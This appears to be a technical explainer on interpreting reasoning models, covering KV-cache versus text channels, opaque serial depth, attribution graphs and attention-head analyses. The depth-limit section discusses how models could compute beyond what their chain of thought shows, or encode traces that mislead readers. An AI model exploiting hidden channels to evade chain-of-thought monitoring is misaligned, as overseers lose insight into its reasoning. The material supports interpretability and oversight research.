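# Interpreting state that language models carry across long reasoning traces

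## How a language model carries state from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train some of these models, known as reasoning models, to write out their working at length before they answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and often runs to thousands of tokens. The model generates each token with one forward pass, a run of the network from its bottom layer to its top that produces a probability for every possible next token. A calculation that starts early in a trace and finishes near its end can therefore span thousands of passes, and the model must carry the intermediate results from one pass to the next.

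Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's output by the computation inside it, and many of their methods deal with a single forward pass. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) judged this approach too fine-grained for reasoning models, because these models take in their own output as they generate it. Explaining a long trace therefore requires knowing how an earlier pass can affect a later one. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the two routes are the written tokens and the intermediate results stored from each pass.

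### One generation step

After a model has processed a prompt and written part of a trace, it begins the next step by looking up its newest token, at position $t$, in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row becomes the initial value of the residual stream at position $t$, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, this vector has 5,120 entries.

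Each layer has an attention part and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the operations in full. The layer first rescales the residual vector to a standard size. It then multiplies the vector by learned matrices, which gives a query $q_t$ for each attention head, along with a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. A rotation whose angle depends on the position goes into the queries and keys, so that word order can affect the matching. The head compares its query with the keys of all positions $s$ up to $t$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

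$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The layer applies another learned matrix to the outputs $o_t$ of all its heads and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. The MLP takes only the residual vector at position $t$ as input and adds its output to that vector.

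After the last layer, an output matrix turns the residual vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax exponentiates and normalises the logits, as it does for the attention weights, to give probabilities, and a random draw from these picks the next token. Users commonly adjust the probabilities to favour likely tokens. For example, Bogdan and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model at temperature 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, and with a top-p value of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. The chosen token joins the text, and its embedding starts the next pass at position $t+1$.

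The forward pass produces keys and values for position $t$ at every layer. All later positions use them, and they never change, because no position can attend to a later one. The software therefore stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a step with the cache computes keys and values only for the new token, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

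The top layer's keys and values are computed from the vector that enters that layer. The vector that leaves it goes only to the output matrix. So anything the top layer adds to the vector at position $t$ can reach later passes only through the sampled token.

### The text channel and the cache channel

The text channel is the influence that earlier passes have on later ones through which tokens they write. The cache channel is the influence they have through cached keys and values when the tokens are held fixed.

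Suppose a trace contains the line "17 × 6 = 102, so". The text channel carries the digits of 102, which every later pass can read as tokens. While processing the comma, the network's middle layers might also compute that 102 is divisible by 3 and store that result in the values cached there. An attention head five hundred tokens later could then copy the result, even though the trace never mentions divisibility. The example is invented, but the architecture permits this kind of transfer at every position.

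If an experimenter changes a token in the middle of a trace, both channels change, because the new token has a different embedding and alters the keys and values at its position and all later ones. To isolate the cache channel, the experimenter has to change the cached entries while keeping the written tokens fixed.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in terms of the text. It treats the model as a fixed function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes the entire text so far and returns one more token, $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $\oplus$ means "append". It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word per round, so only the tokens persist between rounds. This account is correct, but the analogy leaves out part of the mechanism. When a transformer processes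 the text again, it also regenerates the internal results of every earlier position, and attention has access to all of them, as if the person found next to each word the notes they made while writing it.

### How much each channel can hold

The channels differ enormously in size. *Positions Are Not Facts*, a 2026 paper on caches and memory, gives the count of cached numbers per token for ordinary attention as $2 \cdot L \cdot h_{KV} \cdot d_{head}$: a key and a value, for each of $L$ layers and $h_{KV}$ key-value heads, with $d_{head}$ entries apiece. A table published with 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-14B-DS*, a later model, names Qwen2.5-14B as the base from which DeepSeek trained its distilled model. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), that base has 48 layers, and in each of them 40 query heads share 8 key-value heads. The published configuration has a width of 5,120, and 5,120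 divided by 40 heads gives 128 entries per head. (*Reviser* (2026) arrives at the same 128 for the 32-billion-parameter sibling, which has the same width and the same number of heads.) That makes

$$48 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 98{,}304$$

cached numbers per token. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected from this model averaged 4,208 tokens, which brings the total to about 414 million numbers. The model is not unusual in this. *Positions Are Not Facts* lists 81,920 numbers per token for Qwen3-14B and 65,536 for Mistral 7B.

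A sampled token carries far less. The vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens, so specifying one takes $\log_2 151{,}643 \approx 17.2$ bits. (The embedding table has a few hundred extra rows, which the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) attributes to distributed training.) This is an upper limit, because a token that was almost certain in advance adds almost no information.

| | One token | A trace of 4,208 tokens |
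|---|---|---|
| Identity of the written tokens | at most 17.2 bits | at most about 72,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| Cached keys and values | 98,304 numbers | about 414 million numbers |
| The same at 16 bits per number | about 1.6 million bits | about 827 megabytes |

The cache is some 90,000 times larger per token, and a test by Qasim and colleagues suggests that models use even the directions in it that hold little of what they call the spectral energy. In two small models, they cut the key and value projections to half their dimensions, keeping the half with more than 95 per cent of this energy. The output then matched the original in only 5 to 15 per cent of tokens, though token match is a harsh measure, because one early difference changes everything written afterwards.

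### Why the same text reproduces the cache

Running the finished text through the model again rebuilds the same cache, so the cache, though large, is not a separate memory. Keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, which is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point. Randomness only affects which token is sampled, and that token is then part of the text.

Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, including a 1.5-billion-parameter sibling of the DeepSeek model. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 by recomputing the entire text at each step, always taking the most likely token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models. Thirty tokens is very short compared with a 4,000-token trace, but the claim rests on the algebra, which doesn't depend on length. The two methods agree exactly only if they perform operations in the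 same order, because floating-point sums depend slightly on order. Serving software often uses one order to process a long text at once and another to extend it token by token, so in practice the rebuilt cache equals the original up to small numerical error.

In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text. Qasim and colleagues recomputed the model's keys layer by layer from stored residual vectors, using a shortcut that ignored this window and its local position numbering. As a result, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. The same model passed the 30-token test when they fed it the full text.

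Qasim and colleagues conclude that the cache is only a speed optimisation. This is true of storage, but the keys and values themselves still affect what the model computes. A model that runs without a stored cache computes the same keys and values again, and its attention heads use them in the same way. In information-theoretic terms, the cache cannot contain more than the text does, so for a typical trace of the DeepSeek model, all 414 million numbers follow from the weights, the prompt and at most 72,000 bits of tokens. The cache adds the results of computation already done on the text, stored where attention can fetch them.

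Some of that work does not appear in the text. Xing and colleagues averaged cached keys and values into a single vector per text and tested how much these vectors reveal. The vectors were poor general-purpose summaries, scoring 0.59 on one benchmark for sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, compared with 0.95 for a purpose-built model. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a measure built from the cached values separated right from wrong answers on TheoremQA, a set of theorem-based problems, with a score of about 75, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also used cached entries from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to decide when long reasoning was worthwhile. These results are correlations, so they don't show whether the model itself uses the same information in later passes.

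Rerunning a model on the visible text does not always reproduce its cache. If someone masks a passage after the model has processed it, entries computed while the passage was visible still carry its effects. This happens, for example, when a model writes a summary and then loses access to the source text. Editing activations directly also creates a mismatch. In cache steering, a technique described by Xing and colleagues, an experimenter adds vectors to the cached keys and values after the model has processed the prompt. Small language models then write longer and more structured reasoning, and nothing in the prompt accounts for the difference.

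### The depth limit

The cache channel has a large capacity, but it carries results only forward in the text and upward through the layers. A cached entry at layer $\ell$ is computed from the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$. A later position reads the entry through its own attention at layer $\ell$, which adds the result to the residual stream before layer $\ell+1$. The layers below $\ell$ at that position have already run, so they cannot use the result.

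A longer trace therefore lets a model do more unwritten calculation in parallel, but hardly increases the number of sequential steps it can do without writing anything. Suppose a model has to make a chain of table lookups, each of which needs the previous answer and takes one layer. A 48-layer model can chain at most 48 of them without writing anything, whether the trace has a hundred positions or a hundred thousand. To make the forty-ninth lookup, it has to turn an intermediate result into a token, whose embedding enters at the bottom layer of the next pass.

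Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put this argument, which had circulated informally, on a firmer footing. Counting layers is a loose way to measure depth, since nobody has a settled definition of a layer. The three Google DeepMind researchers count elementary operations in a circuit instead. Each operation takes at most two inputs, so a sum of $n$ numbers costs about $\log_2 n$ steps in a tree of pairwise additions. They mark some points of the computation as interpretable, in the standard case the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between such points, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. (They restrict the size of the circuit, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make everything shallow.)

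For Gemma 3 27B, they find a depth of at most $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. At the model's maximum length of over a hundred thousand tokens, the second term is 340, which raises the bound by 3 per cent.

A later refinement from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, includes a formula simple enough to apply to other models. Let $\lambda(x)$ stand for $\log_2 x$ rounded up to a whole number. With width $d$, $n_h$ attention heads, MLP width $m$ and text length $S$, the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

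$$L \left( 8 + \lambda(S) + \lambda(m) + \lambda(d/n_h) + 3\,\lambda(d) \right)$$

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with an MLP width of 13,824 and a trace of 4,208 tokens, the bracketed term is 81 and the depth is 48 × 81 = 3,888 steps. Doubling the trace length adds 48 steps. If the model instead fed its final hidden vector back into the bottom layer after each pass in place of a token, as designs for "latent" reasoning do, the depths of the passes would add up, and the same trace would reach a depth of about 16 million steps.

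So the limit depends on the architecture and does not hold for every system that produces a chain of thought. Recurrent layers pass a running state from each position to the next, so an opaque path can lengthen with every token. Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same layers several times. Sheffield and colleagues note that Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with a kind of recurrent layer, has markedly more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they find somewhat concerning. For closed models, outsiders depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graph of GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship, is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, but OpenAI has not published the architecture.

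Even when a result must pass through tokens, a reader may not be able to find it there, and the depth measure does not show whether they can. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as a bottleneck if the model was first trained on human-readable material and nobody has since deliberately given its tokens a different type of content. Tokens in a trace that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning therefore still count. Levy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtract ten whenever it needs a term, and still finish with the right answer. It could also write only every second term and recompute the rest. In both cases the serial calculation goes through the text, but someone who takes the text at face value gets the wrong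 terms in the first case and only half of them in the second.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled token

A common way to find out what influenced an output is to compute a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when some internal number changes by a tiny amount. Within a fixed text, this works across any distance because attention is a smooth function of the cached keys and values. It fails when the model samples a token. A slight change to a logit nearly always leaves the chosen token the same, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change leads to a different token, and the output jumps, so the gradient is undefined at that point. Always choosing the most likely token causes the same problem.

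As Sheffield and colleagues point out, gradients therefore never flow from the input of one forward pass back into the output of the previous one, even in training. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because it adjusts the probability of the sampled token. That probability is a smooth quantity, so the gradient starts at the token and doesn't have to go through it.

Gradients computed on a finished trace treat its tokens as fixed. They can show how a cached value at position 300 affects a logit at position 4,000, but not whether a slightly different computation at position 300 would have led to another word and then to another line of reasoning. To estimate that influence, researchers have to resample. They cut the trace at the point of interest, have the model write many continuations, and compare the answers with those from continuations that start differently. Each estimate requires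 many full generations and is subject to sampling noise.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

The entries of a 5,120-entry residual vector have no labels, and single entries seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. To work out what the state represents, researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that they each take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French" or "a closing bracket is due". How far the vector extends in a feature's direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

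The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for nearly all $i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages where it is active, so the names are interpretations. The part of $x$ that the sum fails to reconstruct has no name. The standard autoencoder processes the vector of one position at a time.

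A feature can be present without having any effect. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), accordingly lists sparse autoencoders alongside tools that intervene on the network. One such tool is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to test whether they cause a difference in output. In a simple example, Qasim and colleagues ran a small model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on "What language is spoken in France?", replaced the residual stream of the second run with that of the first at a chosen layer, and let the second run continue. It answered "Canberra" whichever of the 30 layers they chose.

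That outcome was guaranteed because the swap replaced all the input to the remaining layers. Patching becomes informative when the experimenter replaces only a part, such as one head's output or the residual stream at one position. If the answer still moves towards that of the other run, the part must have contained information that affects the answer. A null result is harder to interpret because the model may have used a second copy of the information elsewhere. A partial swap can also create mixtures of activations that never occur in normal operation. A cache transplant applies the same method to the cache, replacing the keys and values at chosen positions with those from another run while leaving the tokens in the text unchanged.

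## Tracing why one position attends to another

A researcher can easily record how much weight each attention head at one position in a text gave to any earlier position. Explaining the weight is harder, because it comes from a match between two long vectors whose entries have no labels. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic has been developing a way to break such matches down into features. The main test case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024 that answers without first writing a reasoning trace.

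### What attribution graphs show and what they omit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. These graphs need features whose effects on one another are simple to calculate. MLPs are nonlinear and their neurons tend to mix unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

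The Anthropic version works across layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$, $f^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. Researchers disagree about how much these features add to the network's existing neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found them substantially better than neurons whose small activations had been set to zero,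 whereas *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially existing neurons.

To build a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in as a constant at each position and layer, so that the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves. The researchers also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. With the weights $a_{ts}$ constant, the output of a head is a plain weighted sum of values. The influence of one feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then the strength of the first multiplied by a fixed number,

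$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and residual connections. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

A graph with frozen attention weights leaves out each head's QK circuit, the queries and keys that determine where the head attends. It contains only the OV circuit, the value and output matrices that determine what information the head moves once those weights are set. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", the graph traced each of the three letters to the right word, but "National" had hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that "National" acted mainly on attention patterns, but they could not check this with their interventions, which also held the patterns fixed. They described their graphs as "essentially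 useless" where the choice of position is the main step of the computation.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing half with a method called QK attribution. It works because an attention score, before the softmax, is linear separately in the residual vector at the query position and the one at the key position.

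Call these vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$. The head turns them into a query $W_Q x_q$ and a key $W_K x_k$, and the score is their dot product (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$ and, for now, the positional rotation):

$$(W_Q x_q) \cdot (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream rewrites each vector as a sum of features, a constant vector $b$ and an error $\epsilon$:

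$$x_q = \sum_i f_i^q d_i + b + \epsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j f_j^k d_j + b + \epsilon_k$$

Multiplying out gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^q f_j^k \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \sum_i f_i^q\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j f_j^k\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + E$$

where $E = \epsilon_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k + (x_q - \epsilon_q)^\top W_{QK}\, \epsilon_k$ collects everything that involves an error. The sum is exact. In each term of the first group, the number in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, and measures how strongly that head matches feature $i$ in a query with feature $j$ in a key. A term that pairs $b$ on the query side with a feature on the key side represents a standing preference of the head for that feature, whatever the query contains.

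The researcher then sorts the terms by size and reads the largest ones. If a hundred features are active at each position, one attention score in one head involves 10,000 feature pairs, so the method is practical only if a few pairs dominate and the researcher already knows which heads to examine.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

An edge in the original graphs can run through many heads at once. Suppose a source feature and a target feature are ten layers apart in a model with 40 heads per layer. At each layer, the information can stay where it is or pass through any one of the heads. This gives $41^{10}$ routes, about 13 million billion, which is too many to list each one's share of the edge, even before counting the positions where each hop could stop.

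Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, and a longer route becomes a chain of edges with a named feature at each step. They call this checkpointing. The attention part of an edge, from feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to feature $t$ at position $p_t$, is now a sum with one term per head:

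$$\sum_h f_s f_t \left(d_t^\top O_h V_h\, d_s\right) a^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

The matrix $V_h$ forms the head's value, and $O_h$ writes it back into the residual stream. The bracket therefore measures how much of feature $t$ the head produces when it reads feature $s$, and $a^{h}_{p_t p_s}$ is the weight the head placed on that feature's position. Each term is called a head loading. Scores are worth splitting into pairs for heads with high loadings on an important edge.

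The features for these graphs come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, one set per layer. Two alternatives were to put features on the output of the attention layers or to replace those layers with a kind of transcoder. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Unlike the March graphs, these graphs don't use transcoders, so the influence of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer linear. That part of an edge is therefore a local approximation and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

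### "Aunt Sally"

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph from March has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model wrote the name because it appeared earlier in the text. The standard explanation is induction, in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This requires the position of "Sally" to carry information that the previous token was "Aunt".

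Kamath and colleagues traced both steps. In the first, heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding token. Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query matching key features active on titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt". Their output at "Sally" includes a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. In the second step, heads at the final "Aunt" attend back to "Sally". Their scores reflect both a general tendency to attend to names and a more specific match on names of aunts and uncles.

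To test the second step, they selected the heads with high loadings on the edge, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these features entered those heads' attention scores. Haiku stopped copying the name and predicted generic names for aunts. Because later positions read their keys from the cache, this is equivalent to editing the stored keys at one position while leaving every written token unchanged. So a cached key can carry information beyond the identity of its own token, and the model uses it, here over a distance of half a dozen words. In this case the information is also in the text, since "Aunt" appears one word earlier.

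They suspect they had to change so many heads because when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts to do so and makes up for the loss. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Seeing no change after removing a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

Real attention scores also have several causes. If the text has "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally", and the second mention stops after "Mary", two feature matches contribute separately to the score. "Mary" features in the query match "token after Mary" features in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles match on both sides. The cross terms between these two kinds of features are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because other feature pairs also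 add to the score.

### A multiple-choice question

A reader could guess the mechanism for induction without a graph, but guessing is harder for a question such as "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The March graph connects this answer to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model picked that option over the others. Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that were active on correct options and affected the answer, but they could only conjecture how attention used them.

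In the later analysis, a fairly small set of heads carries the edge. Their scores depend on how "correct answer" features in the keys interact with the query side. The interaction with the constant vector $b$ makes these heads attend to correct answers to some extent all the time, and the interaction with a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens the tendency. To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B, and in further runs also added them to the keys of option A or option C. They took the resulting changes in Haiku's answer as confirmation.

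This case is closer than "Aunt Sally" to the invented divisibility example in the previous section. Nothing in the prompt marks 1945 as correct. The model works that out while it processes the options, stores the result at those positions, and looks it up when it answers. How the model identifies the correct option remains unclear. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the end of World War II contribute, but error nodes obscure the connections between positions, so the computation can't be traced further.

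A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that such features can't be the main mechanism in general, because they aren't always available. For example, if the options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question, so it can't store there which one is correct. The post adds that measurements of individual heads suggest a similar mechanism whether or not a "correct answer" feature is possible. This is compatible with the intervention on Haiku, which used a prompt with the question first. But a mechanism found on one prompt may be a special case of a broader one, as later work on the same head also suggests.

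### "The color of a banana is yellow"

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the question, which is what they had expected it to do.

Tracing back from the answer, they found a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow case and one for discordant statements in the red case. Both get strong input from the position of "banana", but the input features there, many of them fairly generic noun features, did not explain why the outcomes differed. The difference came from which heads carried the edge. One group, which they named concordance heads, carried it for yellow, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it for red. A "yellow" feature in the query and "banana" features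 in the key raise the score of the concordance heads and lower that of the discordance heads, and "red" does the reverse. The two groups then write different features when they read from "banana". Here the comparison takes place in the attention scores, so a graph that adds all heads together does not show it.

The researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the yellow prompt, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads reduced their attention to "banana", the discordance heads increased theirs, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one head of either kind could also flip an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger adjustments than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement,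 so that one failed check is enough for a "No".

The same heads respond to arithmetic. When the prompt is "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5 matches the "5", which raises the score of the concordance heads. If the 5 is changed to a 6, the discordance heads get the higher score. Again, Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first. A model may therefore be able to reject a wrong line of working without computing the right one, but their evidence for arithmetic consists of attention patterns and attributions, with no intervention.

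### From a score to an attention weight

QK attribution explains an attention score, but the attention weight determines how much information moves, and the softmax computes that weight from the scores at all positions. If a pair of features adds 3 to the scaled score of one position, it multiplies the exponential of that score by about 20, but if it adds 3 at every position, no weight changes. The terms for the other positions are available, including the negative ones, but Kamath and colleagues have to look through them by hand to find the competing positions that matter. This problem is worse in a long trace than in a one-line prompt because each score competes with more others.

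Position itself is another complication. If $R_t$ is the rotation that goes into queries and keys at position $t$, the score becomes

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top R_t^\top R_s W_K\, x_k = x_q^\top W_Q^\top R_{s-t} W_K\, x_k$$

so that the matrix in the middle varies with the distance between the two positions. Two features that match strongly at a distance of ten tokens may contribute little at a thousand. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" leaves position out, and so doesn't explain how the heads at "Sally" would choose the nearest title if the text contained several.

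### One head on many texts

The names given to heads so far are based on single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues warn that a head may do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for checking this. Users can browse what a head does across a large body of text and view the attributions for any pair of positions.

One early-layer head in Haiku was already known to help measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. It also links the two tokens into which Haiku's tokenizer splits a year (such as 1 and 776), and the parts of long words. The attributions suggested that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested successive years in a fixed prompt, it responded strongly only up to 1986. A general rule inferred from feature pairs in a few examples can therefore give wrong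 predictions.

By contrast, the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions was most active on texts that contained no such questions. Some were sentiment classifications, and others were dialogues between two speakers. In each, the key had features that marked some content as relevant, the query had features for being about to produce matching content, and the head copied that content. The features differed completely from case to case and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues lean towards seeing this as a single, very general behaviour, but they have looked at only a handful of examples and say they lack a hypothesis precise enough to test.

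For work on carried state, the most useful case is a middle-layer head that tends to attend between things that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one of them is foreign. In 98 per cent of these, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. This happened because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related features at the position of "a", and the later head matched on those features. With "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27.

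So the cache at one word's position can hold information about an earlier, unrelated word. Someone who reads attention patterns as links between words would mistake the attention to "a" for noise.

### Replacing the attention layers as well

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Lorsa reconstructs an attention layer's output from many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit writes in a single direction and shares newly learned queries and keys with a group of other units. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, but the model was too limited to show much else.

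Complete replacement models apply the same combination to larger models. The project page for *Llamascopium*, the OpenMOSS team's software, dates their introduction to 12 February 2026. Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features, now lets visitors generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, according to its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Attention units appear in the graph as separate nodes alongside the transcoder features. For each unit, the site lists the query features, key features and pairs that contributed most to its attention. Users can therefore see a connection and the reason for it in the same graph, without first working out which heads carried it.

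But these units aren't parts of the original model. Because Lorsa learns new queries and keys, a unit could move the right information for a different reason than the original heads do, and only interventions on the original model can rule this out. Luger and colleagues add that a behaviour such as copying, which can involve any token, is split across many units because each unit writes in only one direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead analyses the original heads. It looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which their queries and keys align, and attributes the attention scores to those subspaces.

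### What a long trace would require

Kamath and colleagues analyse prompts of a few lines at most, and each graph explains one output token. Applied to a finished reasoning trace, a single graph could in principle follow the cache channel back from the answer to the start, since attention connects the last position to every earlier one. But the tokens of the trace, like those of the question, would enter as embedding nodes, which have no incoming edges. To explain why the model wrote a particular word at position 300, the researcher has to build a second graph with that word as its output, then further graphs for the words it depended on, and so on back to the prompt.

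No gradient passes through a sampled token, so the links between these graphs would have to come from resampling. A graph can show that a feature raised the probability of "so" over "but", though not whether the rest of the trace would have gone differently after "but".

The size of the task is also a problem. The average trace of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is 4,208 tokens long, which gives about 8.9 million pairs of positions in which one can attend to the other. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads, so there are about 17 billion attention scores, each with thousands of feature pairs. If as many features were active per token as in Haiku's transcoder, one graph would start with nearly a million feature nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that graphs for short prompts can already have millions of edges. Their pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour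 explained, but the pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Changing the model itself may help. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes further training to make a model's attention sparse, which should leave fewer connections to trace.

Errors would accumulate along the chain. In one example from Anthropic's 18-layer research model, features rather than error nodes accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output, by the stricter of two measures. If every graph in a chain of five did equally well and the losses multiplied, features would account for about 8 per cent of the influence across the whole chain. This estimate is rough, and a researcher might do better by following only the best-explained paths. Matching nodes between graphs is also difficult because large dictionaries split concepts into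 many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still listed long contexts among the topics they hoped others would study, and noted that heads that often attend over long distances have been studied less than others.

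## Attention heads that look up information from far back

The longer a text grows, the harder it becomes for an attention head to concentrate on one earlier position, because the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all of them. Suppose one key scores 8 and every other key scores 0. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981 and that of 0 is 1, so among 40 others the matching position gets 2,981/3,021, or 98.7 per cent of the weight. Among 4,000 others, about the length of an average trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it gets 2,981/6,981, or 42.7 per cent. With a score of $s$ and $n$ other keys at zero, the weight is

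$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

The score has to rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length to keep the same weight. In the example, a weight of 98.7 per cent among 4,000 others requires a score of 12.6.

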